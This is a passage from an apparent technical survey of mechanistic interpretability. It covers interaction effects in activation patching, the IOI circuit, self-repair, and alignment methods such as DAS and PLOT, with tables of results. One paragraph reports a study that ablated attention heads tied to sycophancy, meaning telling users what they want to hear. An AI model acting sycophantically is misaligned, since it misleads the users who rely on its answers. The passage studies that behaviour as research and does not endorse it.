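| Probability of the right answer | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Answer (1 if right) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The effects of the two swaps add exactly when measured in logits. When the answer is measured instead, neither swap alone changes it but both together flip it, which is the pattern of an OR gate. The network is the same across the rows. The curvature formula accounts for the difference because Ψ covers every step up to the chosen score, including any curvature added by the last conversion.

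*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends the logit difference for exploratory work because it is a roughly linear function of the residual stream, where the components' outputs add up. Probabilities are not linear in the logits, so adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. If accuracy is the metric, a component that matters can appear to have no effect because it doesn't push the model over the threshold, while one that does can appear responsible for the whole effect. The guide also states that most patching effects are additive in logits, but this is a rule of thumb, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured interactions in GPT-2 small's logits nearly as large as the PIE itself.

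IIA compares answers, so the bottom row applies to it. A researcher who finds no interaction in logits therefore still has to test joint swaps. In this example, a hypothesis that neither component affects the answer passes both single swaps but fails the joint one. Components can also interact in logits without changing the answer. If the margin is 10 logits and two swaps lower it by 1 each when made alone but by 5 when made together, the cross-interaction is 3 logits and the answer stays the same.

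### When one number per pair misleads

The number of cross-interactions grows quickly, and one way to limit it is to measure only pairs and give each pair one signed number. In explainable AI, people commonly read a positive number as *synergy*, meaning two parts do more together than apart, and a negative one as *redundancy*, meaning one can replace the other. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) show how this approach fails for three-way XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are 1.

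Their proof keeps some of the inputs at their actual values and replaces the others with random bits. If any input to a three-way XOR is random, the average output is ½, whatever the other inputs are. The interaction of a pair with the third input random is therefore ½ − ½ − ½ + ½ = 0. The average changes only when all three inputs keep their values. It rises by ½ if the true output is 1 and falls by ½ if it is 0. Some indices, such as Shapley-Taylor, assign each effect to the exact number of inputs it needs, so they give zero for every pair. The Shapley interaction index, from game theory, averages a pair's interaction over all the sets of other inputs that might keep their values. Here it averages 0 and ±½, which gives ±¼.

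The sign of that ¼ depends on the output, so the same mechanism would count as synergy on half of the inputs and as redundancy on the other half. Changing two of the bits directly from 1 to 0 gives them a cross-interaction of −2 when the third bit is held at 1, and +2 when it is held at 0. No single number for the pair is therefore right in both cases, including the average, which is zero and matches neither value.

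Aghilar and colleagues state that their theorem concerns only this function and doesn't rule out signed pair scores for every system. The theorem is also weaker evidence against signed numbers than the paper's title suggests, because a signed term for the trio captures the three-way XOR completely. Pair scores fail here because they leave out that term.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

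As a replacement, Aghilar and colleagues propose three numbers for each component. Let L(C) be the model's average error when the components in C keep their actual values and the others take values drawn from a chosen background distribution. The gain from component i in the context C is the reduction in error from adding it, L(C) − L(C ∪ {i}). One computes this gain in every context and picks out three values: the smallest gain, the largest gain and π, the gain when no other component keeps its value. Then

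$$U = \text{smallest gain}, \qquad R = \pi - U, \qquad S = \text{largest gain} - \pi.$$

U is the unique part, which the component contributes even in the least favourable context. R is the redundant part, which other components can also supply, and S is the synergistic part, which appears only when other components are present. The three add up to the component's largest gain. In three-way XOR, each input has U = 0, R = 0 and S = ½, because knowing it reduces the error only when the other two are known, and then removes all of it.

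Suppose that for the gates in the first table, the actual values are 1, the background is always 0, and the error is the absolute distance from the correct output. A component of AND then gets (U, R, S) = (0, 0, 1), a component of OR gets (0, 1, 0), and a component of the sum gets (1, 0, 0). With only two components, the split adds no information beyond INT, since S equals INT when INT is positive and R equals |INT| when INT is negative. The split becomes informative with three or more components, because one component can then be redundant in some contexts and synergistic in others.

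Even then it can miss redundancy. In the majority network, with the same background and error, adding unit A gains nothing when no other unit is present, 1 when exactly one is, and nothing when both are. Its profile is (0, 0, 1), pure synergy, although the intact network works just as well without A. R misses this because it counts only what the component could do alone. The paper's separate scores for pairs do better because they record the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy that a pair has in any context. Both scores are 1 for A and B, whereas a signed average over the two contexts would be 0.

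The result depends on the choice of error measure. If the error in the sum example is squared, adding the first component reduces it from 4 to 1 and adding the second reduces it from 1 to 0, so a perfectly additive component gets U = 1 and R = 2. The result also depends on the background, which Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge defines the quantity being estimated. They recommend reporting how the profile changes with it. Drawing values separately for each component can also create combinations that no input produces, which they accept as part of what an intervention means. U can be negative when a component does harm in some context, and R then grows by the same amount, so a large R may indicate conflict as well as replaceability.

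The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because n components have 2^n possible sets. Aghilar and colleagues evaluated all 1,024 sets for ten heads of the IOI circuit. All 26 heads in the circuit would require about 67 million evaluations, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small about 2 × 10⁴³. If the background is random, each set also needs repeated draws. For errors between 0 and 1, their worst-case bound requires about 2,100 draws per set to estimate every average within 0.05 with 95% confidence. For ten components, that is more than two million runs on a single input, and it still guarantees R and S only to within 0.2.

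Sampling only some of the sets takes less computation but biases the result. It can only overestimate the smallest gain and underestimate the largest, so the resulting U is an upper bound. To reduce noise, the method also reuses the same background draws for the four sets used to compute each pair's interaction. This reduced noise greatly on the IOI heads but increased it slightly on three-way XOR.

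## How strongly do components interact in trained networks?

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured interaction between components on several tasks and model families. In GPT-2 small, they found that interaction cancels most of the effect of the strongest Name Mover Head and moves another Name Mover Head from 2nd to 142nd in a ranking of all 144 heads. They found little interaction in the same model on the same task when they used different corrupted prompts.

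### Similar prompts hide interaction

They patched every attention head in both directions, averaged each head's NIE (from noising) and PIE (from denoising) over many prompt pairs, and ranked the heads by each average. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. The NIE and PIE differ only by the interaction term, so any disagreement between the rankings comes from interaction.

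In GPT-2 small, the correlation is 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt switches one word between singular and plural, and 0.603 for a gender-bias task. It is 0.513 for the Greater-Than task, where the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and the corrupted prompt replaces 32 with 01. For IOI, the correlation is 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swaps the two names and 0.509 when it uses three unrelated names, so it can vary with the choice of names even when the model and task are the same.

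Vaidvanathan and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 medium and XL and on models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. On Greater-Than and on IOI with unrelated names, the rankings agree even less in larger models. GPT-2 XL has the lowest correlation on Greater-Than, 0.10. The lowest on IOI, 0.15, is in GPT-2 medium, one of the smaller models, so agreement doesn't fall steadily with size. There are no Greater-Than results for Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 because these models don't produce the two-digit year ending as a single token.

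A correlation over all heads is a crude measure, because most heads have little effect on any given task and even a tiny interaction can change their order. But when the researchers gradually moved the patched activation of six IOI heads from its clean to its corrupted value, the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the curvature formula predicts.

The clearest cases without interaction come from Tracr, a compiler that turns human-written programs into transformer weights. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. Tracr stores each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Interaction can occur only where an operation combines the patched variable with something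 else that the corrupted input changes, such as when it compares two counts. Researchers use these programs to benchmark circuit discovery because they know the correct circuit in advance. A method that ignores interaction loses little on this benchmark, so a high score is weak evidence of how well it would do on GPT-2.

### Noising and denoising miss different heads

For the IOI circuit, Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt keeps the sentence template but replaces all the names. The table gives the average effects of eight heads on the logit difference, with their ranks among all 144 heads in parentheses. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

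| Head | Group | PIE (rank) | INT | NIE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
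| L4H11 | Previous Token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

The Name Mover Heads have a large PIE and a strongly negative INT. Denoising L9H9 puts its clean activation, which carries "Mary", into a run that contains neither Mary nor John, and raises the margin for "Mary" by 2.575. Noising L9H9 removes the same activation from a run in which other heads also copy "Mary", and lowers the margin by only 0.294. Noising L9H6 raises the margin, although this head writes the right name.

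The Duplicate Token, Previous Token and Induction Heads show the opposite pattern, with a PIE near zero and an NIE that consists almost entirely of interaction. These heads detect that a name occurs twice, but no name does in the corrupted prompt, so their clean activations have nothing to act on there. The S-Inhibition Heads mostly follow the same pattern, with PIEs between −0.02 and 0.25. The Negative Name Mover Heads lower the margin in both patching directions, but less when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt.

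Each ranking therefore misses a different part of the circuit. The four backup heads that most resemble Name Mover Heads rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE. The nine Duplicate Token, Previous Token and Induction Heads are all in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 is by PIE. The four Induction Heads rank that high by NIE only because the corrupted prompt removes the repeated name. When the corrupted prompt swaps the two names instead, all four drop out of the top 26.

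The PIE also varies so much across prompt pairs that its standard deviation is larger than its mean for 22 of the 26 circuit heads. A statement such as "L9H9 raises the margin by 2.6" therefore describes an average over a set of prompts and can be far off for any one of them.

### Ablating the circuit costs more than ablating every head

Interaction among whole groups of heads is just as large. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of three sets of heads with those from the corrupted prompt, at every position, and measured how far the logit difference fell:

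| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

If the two groups had additive effects, ablating all the heads would cause a drop of 6.19. The actual drop is 3.68, so the cross-interaction is −2.52, allowing for rounding. Ablating every head also causes a smaller drop than ablating the circuit alone, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

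This can happen because the effect of the other 118 heads changes sign. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, so they help the model to answer, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is removed, because they then push the model toward the wrong name. None of the labels "helpful", "harmful" or "irrelevant" fits these heads in both cases. Testing the circuit only by ablating everything else would show the 1.44 drop but not the reversal.

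Pairwise measurements locate some of the dependence inside the circuit. A negative cross-interaction means each head matters less once the other is removed, and a positive one means it matters more. The interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition Head with a Duplicate Token, Previous Token or Induction Head, as expected if the S-Inhibition Head passes on what the other head detects. It is positive for all eight pairs of an S-Inhibition Head with a Negative Name Mover Head. Without the S-Inhibition Head L8H6, each Negative Name Mover Head does about half as much harm. Without the Name Mover Heads, L10H7 stops being harmful and raises the margin by 0.27.

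Not all of the backup heads compensate when the Name Mover Heads are ablated. Wang and colleagues picked these eight because each had a direct effect above a 2% threshold after that ablation, and noted that only four behaved like Name Movers. In the newer measurements, three of those four have about the same effect whether or not the Name Mover Heads are present. Other backup heads do respond to the ablation, with the NIE of L10H2 growing from 0.05 to 0.31 and that of L11H2 changing from −0.36 to 0.24. INT doesn't identify these two heads, so a researcher looking for backups has to ablate the heads they might replace. INT is −0.07 for L10H2 and almost exactly zero for L11H2, and it is more negative for all three of the heads that don't respond.

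MLPs, like attention heads, can compensate for each other. In the Greater-Than circuit of GPT-2 small, ablating MLP 1 lowers the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107. The joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 0.216, which is a positive cross-interaction. The earlier account of this circuit described the first MLPs as a chain in which most rely on those before them, but a pure chain would give a negative cross-interaction.

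### A second analysis of the same circuit

Aghilar and colleagues applied their unique, redundant and synergistic scores to IOI in GPT-2 small. They chose ten heads from five groups and evaluated every subset of the ten, replacing each excluded head's output with its average over 30 sentences without a repeated name. They later extended the analysis to 26 heads.

In their scores, synergy corresponds to a negative cross-interaction and redundancy to a positive one. With that translation, the two papers agree on the S-Inhibition Heads:

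| S-Inhibition Heads paired with | Cross-interaction (Vaidvanathan and colleagues) | Mean synergy minus redundancy, 26 heads (Aghilar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Induction Heads | −0.503 to −0.018 | 0.430 |
| Duplicate Token Heads | −0.167 to −0.012 | 0.058 |
| Previous Token Heads | −0.252 to −0.004 | 0.112 |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 0.112 to 0.630 | −0.877 |

The cross-interactions can be compared with the synergy and redundancy scores only by sign. The cross-interactions describe the circuit with every other head intact, while the scores take the most extreme value over many contexts. The two sets of 26 heads also differ in three members.

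The PIEs for individual heads can't be compared with the scores from Aghilar and colleagues. L9H9 has the largest PIE in the model, 2.575, but on its own it contributes −0.052 in their ten-head analysis. The PIE comes from inserting an activation that the head computed while every earlier head was working. Aghilar and colleagues instead let the head run again after ablating the other nine, including the S-Inhibition Heads that direct it to the right name. Their scores also depend on which heads are in the analysis. The synergy of L9H9 is 0.586 with ten heads and 2.560 with 26.

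In the paper's ten-head results, synergy exceeds redundancy both among Name Mover Heads (0.272 against 0.165) and among S-Inhibition Heads (0.200 against 0.039), although the paper describes pairs within a group as mainly redundant. With 26 heads, redundancy exceeds synergy by 0.03 or less. Heads with the same role therefore may not be able to replace one another.

### Self-repair and overdetermination

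The backup heads are the best-known example of *self-repair*, in which ablating a component changes what later components do, so part of the behaviour survives. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described it with a toy model in *The Hydra Effect*. A component x normally equals the input u, and the output is y = x + f(x, u), where f is the response of later components. Setting x to 0 can leave the output unchanged in two ways. With *erasure*, f = −x, so the output is 0 for any x. With self-repair, f is 0 when x equals u and becomes u when x is set to 0, so the output is u in both cases.

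Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, treated such cases as a problem with the idea of causation behind patching. On David Lewis's counterfactual theory (1973), a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. If several similar causes are present at once, the effect is *overdetermined*, meaning it would still happen if any one of them were removed. A method that removes them one at a time therefore misses them all, as in the majority network from earlier. Mueller also objected that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. In the toy model of self-repair, changing x changes f, and changing f alone changes y, but changing x does not change y. An explanation built by linking each component to the ones it affects could therefore contain a path from x to y even though x has no overall effect on y.

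Researchers disagree about what causes self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced part of it to the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream, and part to late neurons that counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is removed. According to Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one.

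They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons account for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Ablation only compares such a neuron's presence with its absence. The researchers instead moved its activation in steps, from its normal value (a dose λ of 1), through the midpoint between a true statement and its false twin (0), to the value on the twin (−1). At each step they measured how much other neurons and directions contributed to the right verdict. A backup that switches on after damage would stay flat and then rise. A component that opposes the main neuron all the time would give a straight line,

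$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda,$$

where $E_r$ is the contribution of direction r, $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the main neuron, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative for a *counterweight* that opposes it.

Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach fit the pattern, all as counterweights. The researchers selected the 81 directions for promoting or suppressing words about truth and falsity, so the sample is not random. The response levels off beyond a full swap, so the line describes only the normal range of activations.

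A counterweight is similar to partial erasure, and it can look like a backup even in a linear network. Suppose a component writes 1, a later one multiplies this by −0.4 and adds the result, and the output is 0.6. Ablating the first component removes its 1 but lowers the output by only 0.6, so a backup seems to have restored the other 0.4. Ablating the counterweight alone raises the output by 0.4, and ablating both lowers it by 0.6. The two separate effects add up to a drop of 0.2, so the cross-interaction is +0.4. A pair of backups also has a positive cross-interaction, but the high-level model can represent a counterweight using a link with a negative weight, without a backup mechanism.

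Some evidence points to more than one mechanism. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studies Pythia-410M, a small open model, after the removal of ten *retrieval heads*, which fetch information from earlier in the text. It reports that the standing suppression of the copied token fell almost to zero, as the counterweight account predicts, but the response of backup heads grew. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the selected backup heads did not reproduce that growth, whereas heads that suppress copying did respond to such a cut. The backup heads therefore seem to react to the removal through other components.

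### Backups in larger models

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a way to find backup heads without testing every combination. They measure how much ablating a head changes the model's output, then remove a chosen set of primary heads and measure the same head again. The head's score is the increase in its effect. This score combines the head's interactions with all subsets of the removed set, including high-order interactions, and requires two extra evaluations per head.

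In GPT-2 small, ablating the three Name Mover Heads lowered an IOI margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight backup heads lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. When the researchers ranked the remaining 141 heads by their score, a backup head came above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave 40%, which is worse than chance, so the result depends on which heads are removed. When the researchers removed the Name Mover Heads and held the heads selected by their score at their normal activations, the margin fell sharply, which shows that changes in the selected heads compensate for the removal.

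This seems to conflict with the finding that three backup heads hardly respond to the loss of the Name Mover Heads, but the two papers measure different things. Gong and colleagues set heads to zero and score changes across the whole vocabulary, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues substitute activations from the corrupted prompt and compare only two names. A head can also outrank most of the other 133 without its effect growing much.

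The method also worked on eight models outside the GPT-2 family, from six architecture families. In all eight, adding the heads it selected completed the circuit better than adding the same number of randomly chosen heads. This suggests that components with conditional effects are common in language models, though it doesn't measure how large the interactions are.

Other joint ablations in language models are harder to interpret. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) removed ten heads involved in three kinds of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The joint effect was 0.96 times the sum of the separate effects for one kind and 1.27 to 1.48 times for the others. The paper takes the higher ratios as a sign that the heads depend on each other. However, it measures effects by KL divergence, a distance between output distributions that grows roughly with the square of a small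 change in the logits. If two small, equal logit changes in the same direction simply add, their joint divergence is about twice the sum of their separate divergences. The higher ratios could therefore arise without any interaction in the logits.

### Joint effects smaller than the sum

In three other measurements, the joint effect was well below the sum of the individual effects. Their authors call this redundancy, whereas Aghilar and colleagues use the word for the opposite case. Ablating two components that can replace each other, like the inputs of an OR gate, does more damage than the sum of ablating each alone. One would expect damage below the sum if the components form a chain, if both are necessary, or if the first ablation already causes most of the possible damage.

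*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated attention heads and selected MLP neurons in medical language models. In one model with 8 billion parameters, the effect of ablating them together was 1.806 less than the sum of their separate effects, a shortfall of about 24%. In the other models, the joint effect was within 0.36 of the sum. The paper describes the 24% shortfall as a single measurement that nobody has replicated, and does not interpret the smaller gaps.

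*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a stronger result in a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collider experiments. It tested all 15 pairs of six circuit heads. Ablating two first-layer heads separately caused performance drops that sum to 2.244, but ablating both together caused a drop of only 0.732. At least one of these heads must cause a drop of 1.122 or more alone, so ablating the other as well restores some performance, which would not happen if the heads were just substitutes for each other. Pairs that combined a head from this layer with one from the next had nearly additive effects, so interaction can be strong within one part of a circuit and almost absent between parts.

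The largest count of joint effects comes from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent activations with a small number of active *features*, and ablated eight triplets of features in every combination. Across 5,000 measured effects on later features, the joint effect of a triplet was smaller than the sum of its features' separate effects in 94.1% of cases, additive in 5.8% and larger in 0.14%. The average ratio of the joint effect to the sum was 0.59 for triplets from the same biological pathway, compared with about 0.75 for pairs.

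Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant and has no logic gates that need several features at once. The measurements support neither conclusion well. Each triplet has one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11, so the earliest can act through the later ones. Both this kind of chain and an AND gate make the joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The ratio also divides the joint effect by the sum of the absolute separate effects, so effects with opposite signs count as below additive even when they add perfectly. For example, separate effects of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 give a joint effect of 0.6, but their absolute values sum to 1.0, so the ratio is 0.6. The one triplet that mixed two pathways had a ratio of 0.56, slightly lower than the same-pathway average, which is hard to explain if shared biological information causes the overlap.

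## How are high-level variables located and swapped together?

The measurements in trained networks show how the effects of ready-made components, such as attention heads, combine. To test a high-level model, a researcher has to start instead from a variable, such as "the first pair matches", and find what in the network carries it. If the model has several variables, the researcher has to find a separate place for each before swapping them together.

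### Directions instead of neurons

Early work on causal abstraction matched each variable with a group of neurons. The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of neurons, and there are already about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32. Such a group may also not exist, as in the AND network with the 20-degree rotation. There is even less reason to expect one in a transformer. Its components read the residual stream through weight matrices, so they can use a direction that runs across all the coordinates as easily as a single coordinate.

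*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions to swap by gradient descent. The researcher first picks a high-level model, a location in the network and the number of coordinates, k, for the variable. DAS then starts with a random rotation matrix R and updates it in the following loop.

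1. Record the activations h(b) and h(s) at the location for a base input b and a source input s.
2. Rotate both by R.
3. In the rotated base, replace the k coordinates assigned to the variable with those of the rotated source.
4. Rotate the result back and let the later layers compute the output from it.
5. Measure how far this output is from the high-level model's prediction for the same swap.
6. Adjust R to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay frozen.

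After training, the researcher reports the IIA of the learned alignment. The search maximises agreement with the high-level model, and IIA measures that same agreement, so the score is more informative when it is computed on swaps that were not used in training.

For m variables, each variable j gets its own group of rotated coordinates and its own source s_j. The activations after the swap are

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\Big(P_0\,R\,h(b) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} P_j\,R\,h(s_j)\Big).$$

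Here $P_j$ keeps the coordinates of variable j and sets all others to zero, and $P_0$ keeps only the coordinates that belong to no variable. In the rotated AND network, if the base input is (0, 0), replacing the first rotated coordinate with its value from (1, 0) and the second with its value from (0, 1) gives the same activations as the input (1, 1). The network then outputs 1, as AND predicts.

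Because the groups lie at right angles, one swap can't overwrite another and their order doesn't matter. Two subspaces that a researcher fits separately may not be at right angles, so a swap in one can change the other. For example, if their directions meet at 60 degrees, every unit written along the second adds half a unit along the first. Even when the groups are at right angles, the effects of the swaps aren't necessarily additive.

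Every swap in the formula leaves the remainder at its values on the base input. Yet *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as testing a hypothesis in which the remainder is causally irrelevant.

### The hierarchical equality experiment

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the matching-pairs task, which they call hierarchical equality. They represented each object with four random numbers and trained a network with three hidden layers until it answered every training and test example correctly, whereas the weights in the 2025 theory were set by hand.

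The comparison covers three high-level models, all of which solve the task. The first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The second stores only the result for the left pair. The third stores only the identity of the first object and computes the rest in the final step. The table gives the IIA in the first hidden layer, where guessing would achieve about 0.5.

| Neurons in the layer | Coordinates per variable | Both relations | Left relation only | First object only |
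|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

The model with both relations does at least as well as the model with one. But the "both" column combines joint and single-variable swaps. According to the paper's appendix, each example for this model randomly swaps either both variables from two sources or one variable from one source. If half the swaps were joint and all the single-variable swaps succeeded, a score of 0.97 would mean that 94% of the joint swaps succeeded, and 0.88 would mean 76%. The scores are also the best of three runs, measured on the training swaps.

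The perfect score is the weakest evidence about joint swaps. The two variables have eight coordinates each and fill all 16 dimensions of the layer, so joint swaps only produce states that single swaps already produce, as in the hand-built network. The rows with 0.97 are better evidence because 12 of 16 or 24 of 32 coordinates keep their base values, so joint swaps create new states.

The old search over neuron groups reached just 0.60 for both relations in this layer, although it tried only groups of adjacent neurons. DAS also failed to find the first object's identity inside the subspace for the left relation (0.50 to 0.51), so this subspace seems to hold the relation and not the objects it compares.

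A second experiment used BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. The high-level model has one variable for whether the new word follows from the old, as "animal" follows from "dog", and another for whether the sentence contains a negation, which reverses the answer. With 256 coordinates per variable at the position BERT uses for classification, adding the second variable sometimes lowered the score:

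| Layer | Entailment only | Negation and entailment |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

One can't attribute the falls at layers 7 and 11 to interaction. The second column adds swaps of negation alone as well as joint swaps, and the paper doesn't separate them, so DAS may simply have failed to find negation at those layers. Layer 9 is more informative than anything in the equality experiment. A third of the coordinates keep their values from the base there, and an average that rounds to 1.00 leaves almost no room for failed joint swaps, at least on the training data. (The paper's scores for the search over neuron groups are no help as a comparison, because all nine are identical to those printed for the equality task, which looks like a copying error.)

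Even a perfect score did not establish what the entailment variable represented. DAS found a smaller subspace within the variable's subspace that encoded the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the apparent representation of the two words' relation was a "data structure" in which layer 9 stores the words side by side.

### What later methods changed

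DAS in its original form requires the researcher to guess how many coordinates a variable needs. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, learns this number along with the rotation. It lines up the rotated coordinates and places movable boundaries between the variables. Coordinate i belongs to variable j with the weight

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{i-c_j}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{c_{j+1}-i}{\beta}\right),$$

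where $c_j$ and $c_{j+1}$ are the boundaries and σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. During training, each source contributes to a coordinate in proportion to its weight. As β shrinks, the weights approach 0 or 1 and the boundaries become sharp. The definition allows for several variables with a source each, though the 2026 studies that use the method fit one variable at a time. HyperDAS, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025, also automates part of the search.

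Other work tests whether a swap changes only the intended variable. *RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark for this that uses attributes of entities, such as a city's country, continent and language. A good swap of the country changes the model's answer about the country without changing its answers about the other attributes. The best method on this benchmark, multi-task DAS, trains for both goals at once and needs subspaces with only 4% of the available dimensions. It separates language from continent, but country and language remain hard to separate, as do latitude and longitude. Each subspace is fitted using several attributes, but the test still swaps one attribute and checks the others. The test can therefore detect a subspace that carries two attributes, but not an interaction between two attributes changed together.

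*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) replaces most of the training with a matching problem. It records how the output changes, over many base–source pairs, when each high-level variable is swapped and when each candidate site in the network is swapped. Optimal transport, a method for pairing up two collections with the least total mismatch, then matches all the variables with all the sites at once. On hierarchical equality, this reached an average IIA of 0.993 in 4 seconds, against 0.997 in 184 seconds for a full DAS search. On multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2 2B, the matching alone reached 0.861. Using the matching only to choose the layer, and DAS to learn the subspace, reached 0.875 in 25 minutes, against 0.896 in 510 minutes for DAS in every layer.

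These scores are averages over variables, each swapped alone. The joint matching can also choose overlapping sites for different variables. In one run, the sites chosen for the position of the right answer and for its letter both included parts of layers 20 and 21, so the two swaps might have interfered if made together. Chang and colleagues write that a high IIA supports a match on the pairs tested but doesn't by itself establish a constructive abstraction.

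### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is the broadest comparison of these methods. One of its two tracks fixes a high-level model for each task and scores how well a method locates that model's variables. In two-digit addition, for example, the variable is the carry from the ones to the tens. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, the swap changes the carry from 1 to 0, so the network should answer 32 instead of 42.

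The table gives the IIA in percent at the best layer for DAS and for a crude baseline that swaps the whole activation vector. It covers easy science questions from the ARC dataset and questions about the colours of objects.

| Variable | DAS, Gemma-2 2B | Whole vector, Gemma-2 2B | DAS, Llama-3.1 8B | Whole vector, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions: position of the answer | 93 | 77 | 91 | 68 |
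| Colour questions: letter of the answer | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Science questions: position of the answer | 88 | 74 | 84 | 72 |
| Science questions: letter of the answer | 94 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| City: continent | 85 | 62 | 83 | 62 |
| City: country | 67 | 57 | 64 | 53 |
| City: language | 70 | 56 | 70 | 57 |
| Addition: carry | 35 | 35 | 65 | 45 |

The scores for the letter are the highest but the least informative, because swapping the whole vector does as well or better. They show only that some late layer determines the output, which was already accepted. For the position of the answer and the facts about cities, DAS beats the baseline by 10 to 23 points, which is evidence of a narrower location. All the scores exclude examples that the language model gets wrong without any swap.

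Mueller and colleagues score one variable at a time, so the table doesn't show whether the position and the letter could take their values from two different sources. Their IOI task bears more directly on interaction, because its high-level model predicts the logit difference from two signals in the S-Inhibition Heads, the position and identity of the repeated name, and assumes that their contributions are additive. With DAS, the mean squared error was 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity, so a typical prediction misses by about 1.5 logits. Mueller and colleagues don't estimate how much of that error comes from the missing interaction term.

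The benchmark paper describes the carry result for Gemma-2 as chance-level and the one for Llama-3.1 as a faint sign of success. It suggests that these models may have no carry variable or may represent it non-linearly.

Other researchers could try to beat these baselines in a shared task later in 2025. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that one team entered the track for variables with two methods and made significant gains using low-dimensional and non-linear projections. A non-linear alignment is also far more flexible than a linear one in fitting whatever the high-level model predicts, so its gains need stricter controls.

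### Present practice

The most convincing recent application is *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Llama-3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The paper uses DAS to look for three variables: the starting month, the offset and the resulting month. Before the MLP in layer 18, both inputs have an IIA above 95%. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points, and DAS can locate the resulting month instead. The same happens for weekdays, hours and plain addition.

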